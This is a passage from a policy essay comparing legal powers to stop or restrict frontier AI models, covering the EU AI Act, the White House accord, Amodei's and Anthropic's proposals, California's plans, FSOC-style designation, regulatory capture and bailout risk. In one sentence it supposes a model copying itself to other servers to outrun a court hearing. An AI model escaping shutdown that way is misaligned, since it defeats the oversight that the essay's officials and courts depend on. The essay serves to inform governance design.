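The European Commission has had clearer legal powers since August 2026. It can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can request safeguards if its evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. It can also request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts.

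This procedure suits a dispute about safeguards better than an emergency. The Commission may start with a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and the Act sets no emergency timetable. The Act also largely leaves out internal models, such as the research agents in the invented hospital case.

The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. The accord is voluntary and does not give anyone the power to stop a model. If an auditor told the board that a shutdown plan did not work, the board could ignore the advice.

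Amodei wants Congress to go much further. In June he proposed that the government be able to block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable. In November he also proposed letting it temporarily halt development, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Government agencies or licensed independent organisations would test the models, UA.News reports.

He would also bar developers from using a new frontier model to build its successors for 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of this rule that exempts safety research, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A waiting period has an advantage over a halt order because nobody has to prove a danger before it applies. Evaluators would have time to study the model before it could speed up research on the next one.

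The wait could also reduce American developers' lead over Chinese models. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months, so a 90-day delay would equal a quarter to half of it. The actual loss would be smaller, because developers could still sell the new model and do research with older ones.

In its October letter to California, Anthropic proposed instead that a court could suspend a model at the request of the state's attorney general. The attorney general would first have to persuade a judge, which protects a developer from an official with a grudge. But if a model is copying itself to other servers, even a same-day hearing may be too late. California's advisers would put the shutdown before the court hearing.

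As with a developer's own triggers, whether officials should act before or after a court reviews the order depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Officials could stop a company's research agents first and argue about it in court later. If hospitals use the model, officials could immediately revoke its permission to send prescriptions and give a judge 24 hours to decide whether to withdraw the model entirely. American law already gives a court 24 hours to review the takeover of a large financial company.

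| Power | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | How to challenge it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export control letter, used in June 2026 | Commerce Department | The government's own assessment | Same day | Lawsuit, with limited grounds |
| EU AI Act, in force | European Commission | Information from the developer and evaluations | No emergency timetable | EU courts |
| White House accord, voluntary | The company | Internal controls and an external auditor | When the company chooses | Not applicable |
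| Amodei's federal proposal | Federal regulator | Tests by agencies or licensed outsiders | Before release, or during development | He calls for safeguards against arbitrary decisions |
| Anthropic's proposal to California | A judge, at the attorney general's request | Evidence presented in court | As fast as the court acts | Presumably an ordinary appeal |
| California advisers' proposal | State officials | An imminent danger that the developer has not dealt with | Immediately | Court can suspend the order |

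All these powers would only let officials stop or restrict a model, not run the developer, sell it or wind it down, as the FDIC can with a failed bank. This limit hardly mattered in June, because Anthropic had plenty of money and could still offer its other models, but it would matter if a developer ran out of money during a suspension or its managers ignored the order.

Any public body would find it difficult to run a frontier AI developer. The FDIC keeps a list of executives who could take over a bank, and many people have run banks. Far fewer have run a frontier AI developer, and most of them probably work for a competitor. A more realistic power would let an appointed custodian guard the weights, pay the security staff and keep a safe fallback model running while a bankruptcy court dealt with the rest of the company.

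### Bills before Congress

Members of Congress have suggested several approaches. The House bill that would make developers prepare a staged shutdown procedure would also let the government order a shutdown, according to Mandiner. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan drafted the Great American AI Act, which Ball describes as very close to his own plan for independent audits of AI companies. The act was still a discussion draft in June.

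Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban "superintelligent" AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Casar thinks slowing development is not enough. With a ban, officials would not have to weigh each model's benefits against its dangers in an emergency. But someone would still have to decide which models were too powerful, which would require much the same evidence as a halt order.

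Democratic victories in the midterm elections have made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have been poorly received outside Anthropic. Any bill that Congress has not passed by early January will lapse when the new Congress begins, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

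### Rules for companies or rules for models

A law also has to specify whom it covers. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued that the main rules should apply to companies rather than individual models. They suggested that a company's spending on AI research and development could determine whether it was covered.

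Ball gave further reasons in his June article. Developers make many models and replace them often. A threshold based on computing power goes out of date, because a model that takes a huge amount to train today will take much less a year from now. In future, a model's weights might change daily or differ between users. Some of the most important decisions, such as how closely to supervise research agents, concern the whole company.

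These are good reasons for making the company write the plan. A bank likewise writes one living will for its whole business, not one for each loan. But rules that apply only to companies with large research budgets can miss a dangerous model held by a small company. If a company with 20 employees obtained stolen weights, its research budget would be far below any sensible threshold. Officials would still need the power to stop that model, whoever was running it.

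The two kinds of failure also need different thresholds. A developer that spends $10 billion on research but has no customers could create a dangerous model, yet its insolvency would interrupt very few services. Another company might spend $100 million a year on a modest model that checks prescriptions at 2,000 hospitals. It would need an insolvency plan more urgently than the larger company. Mehta's "systemically important" tier, based partly on computing power, would probably include only the larger company.

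### What happened to designated financial firms

The United States has tried designating individual companies before. The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators led by the Treasury secretary. The council can designate a nonbank financial company for Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten financial stability. Designation requires a two-thirds vote that includes the secretary. The council designated AIG, GE Capital and Prudential in 2013 and the insurer MetLife in 2014.

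MetLife sued, and in March 2016 a federal judge cancelled its designation. She found that the council had departed from its own guidance by not assessing how likely MetLife was to get into serious financial trouble. The council had also refused to consider what the designation would cost the company. The government appealed but dropped the case in 2018.

By then the council had released AIG and GE Capital, which had sold much of its business. It released Prudential later in 2018, leaving no company designated under this power. The council made designation harder in 2019 and easier in 2023, and in 2026 it proposed to revise its approach again.

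GE Capital's case suggests that designation can encourage a company to become smaller and simpler, although its parent also wanted to return to manufacturing. MetLife's case shows how easily a court can overturn a designation if officials have not followed their own criteria. The council's question about the likelihood of failure would be especially hard to answer for AI developers, because there is no long record of their failures. Congress could avoid this problem by basing designation on how much harm a failure would do, regardless of how likely it is.

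Congress could also replace case-by-case decisions with a numerical threshold, as it did for banks. A bank with $250 billion in assets has to file a living will without anyone first proving that it is dangerous. The council took three years to make its first designations, a period in which a frontier developer could replace its main model many times. Either approach would require a new law, because the council can designate only financial companies.

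### Would the rules protect the largest developers?

Critics suspect that Anthropic wants strict rules to secure its own position, a charge that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) anticipated in June. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, repeated it in November. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that established developers can afford large numbers of lawyers and would end up writing the rules that keep others out.

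Fixed costs favour large companies. If audits and drills cost $20 million a year, that equals 0.04 percent of revenue for a developer that takes in $50 billion and 10 percent for one that takes in $200 million. A threshold would exempt the smaller company, but that company might then avoid growing past it. Congress could reduce this problem by adding duties gradually, starting with a list of critical customers and an emergency contact.

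Sacks made a related complaint when he accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that license American drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but an industry can thrive while few new companies enter it. The better reply is that developers would bear these costs only when their models or customers made a failure dangerous to other people.

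The choice of regulator also affects who has influence. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American securities brokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart report that Altman and Elon Musk praised the idea. Support from the companies that would have to obey the rules is a reason to look closely at who would sit on the body's board, though it does not make the rules bad.

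Ramzanali and Lenhart prefer a new expert agency that would also promote competition and protect people's data. Ball proposes that the government license several private auditing organisations, because they could buy computing power quickly and pay technical experts more than the civil service can. He accepts that at first these auditors would mostly check whether developers followed their own safety policies, even if those policies were weak.

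Congress could have Ball's auditors gather evidence but leave the decision to halt a model to a public agency, which developers could not replace with a more lenient one. The agency would need some technical staff of its own to check what the auditors told it.

### Could officials abuse the power?

Le Pogam also objects, unfairly, that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's June essay called for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions", as Rozenshtein notes. But there is a real danger that officials would misuse this power. When Commerce restricted Fable 5, the Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, and the company was fighting that decision in court. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the new order, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models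 with comparable hacking abilities.

None of this proves that Commerce acted out of hostility, but a fair procedure would have made such an abuse harder. If the law had required officials to treat models with the same dangerous ability alike, Commerce would have had to restrict several companies' models or explain why Fable 5 was different. The law could also require officials to publish their reasons within a few days, leaving out details that would help attackers, and could make an order expire after two weeks unless a judge renewed it.

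Without a new law, developers would still face political pressure, because officials have already shown that they can use export controls. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite two legal scholars who consider this kind of informal "presidential regulation" less transparent, accountable and stable than ordinary law. Anthropic and OpenAI both objected to the government's case-by-case approach, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A new law would help only if Congress also limited the use of export control letters. Otherwise an official could ignore the new procedure and send another letter.

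Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules than Congress does, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). This would make it harder for a developer to escape all supervision by winning over one federal agency. But more politicians could then stop the same model, and their orders might conflict. If one state ordered a developer to delete its copies of the weights while federal investigators needed them as evidence, the developer could not satisfy both.

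### Would designation signal a bailout?

Calling a developer systemically important signals to investors that its failure would hurt many other people. If they conclude that the government would rescue it, the designation would create the same moral hazard that bank bailouts did.

Financial companies' experience suggests that this effect need not be large. MetLife went to court to escape its designation, which it probably would not have done if it had expected a valuable promise of rescue. Cetorelli and Traina estimated that banks' funding costs also rose under the living will rules. In both cases, the label came with extra duties.

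Congress could give designated developers duties but no right to public loans, and name the category after those duties instead of the danger. Both steps would weaken the signal that the government will rescue these companies. "Companies that must file a shutdown plan" suggests a rescue less than "systemically important laboratories" does. Investors would still wonder whether officials would rescue a failing developer whose model ran in thousands of hospitals, but they would have less reason to expect it if those hospitals had already tested a replacement.
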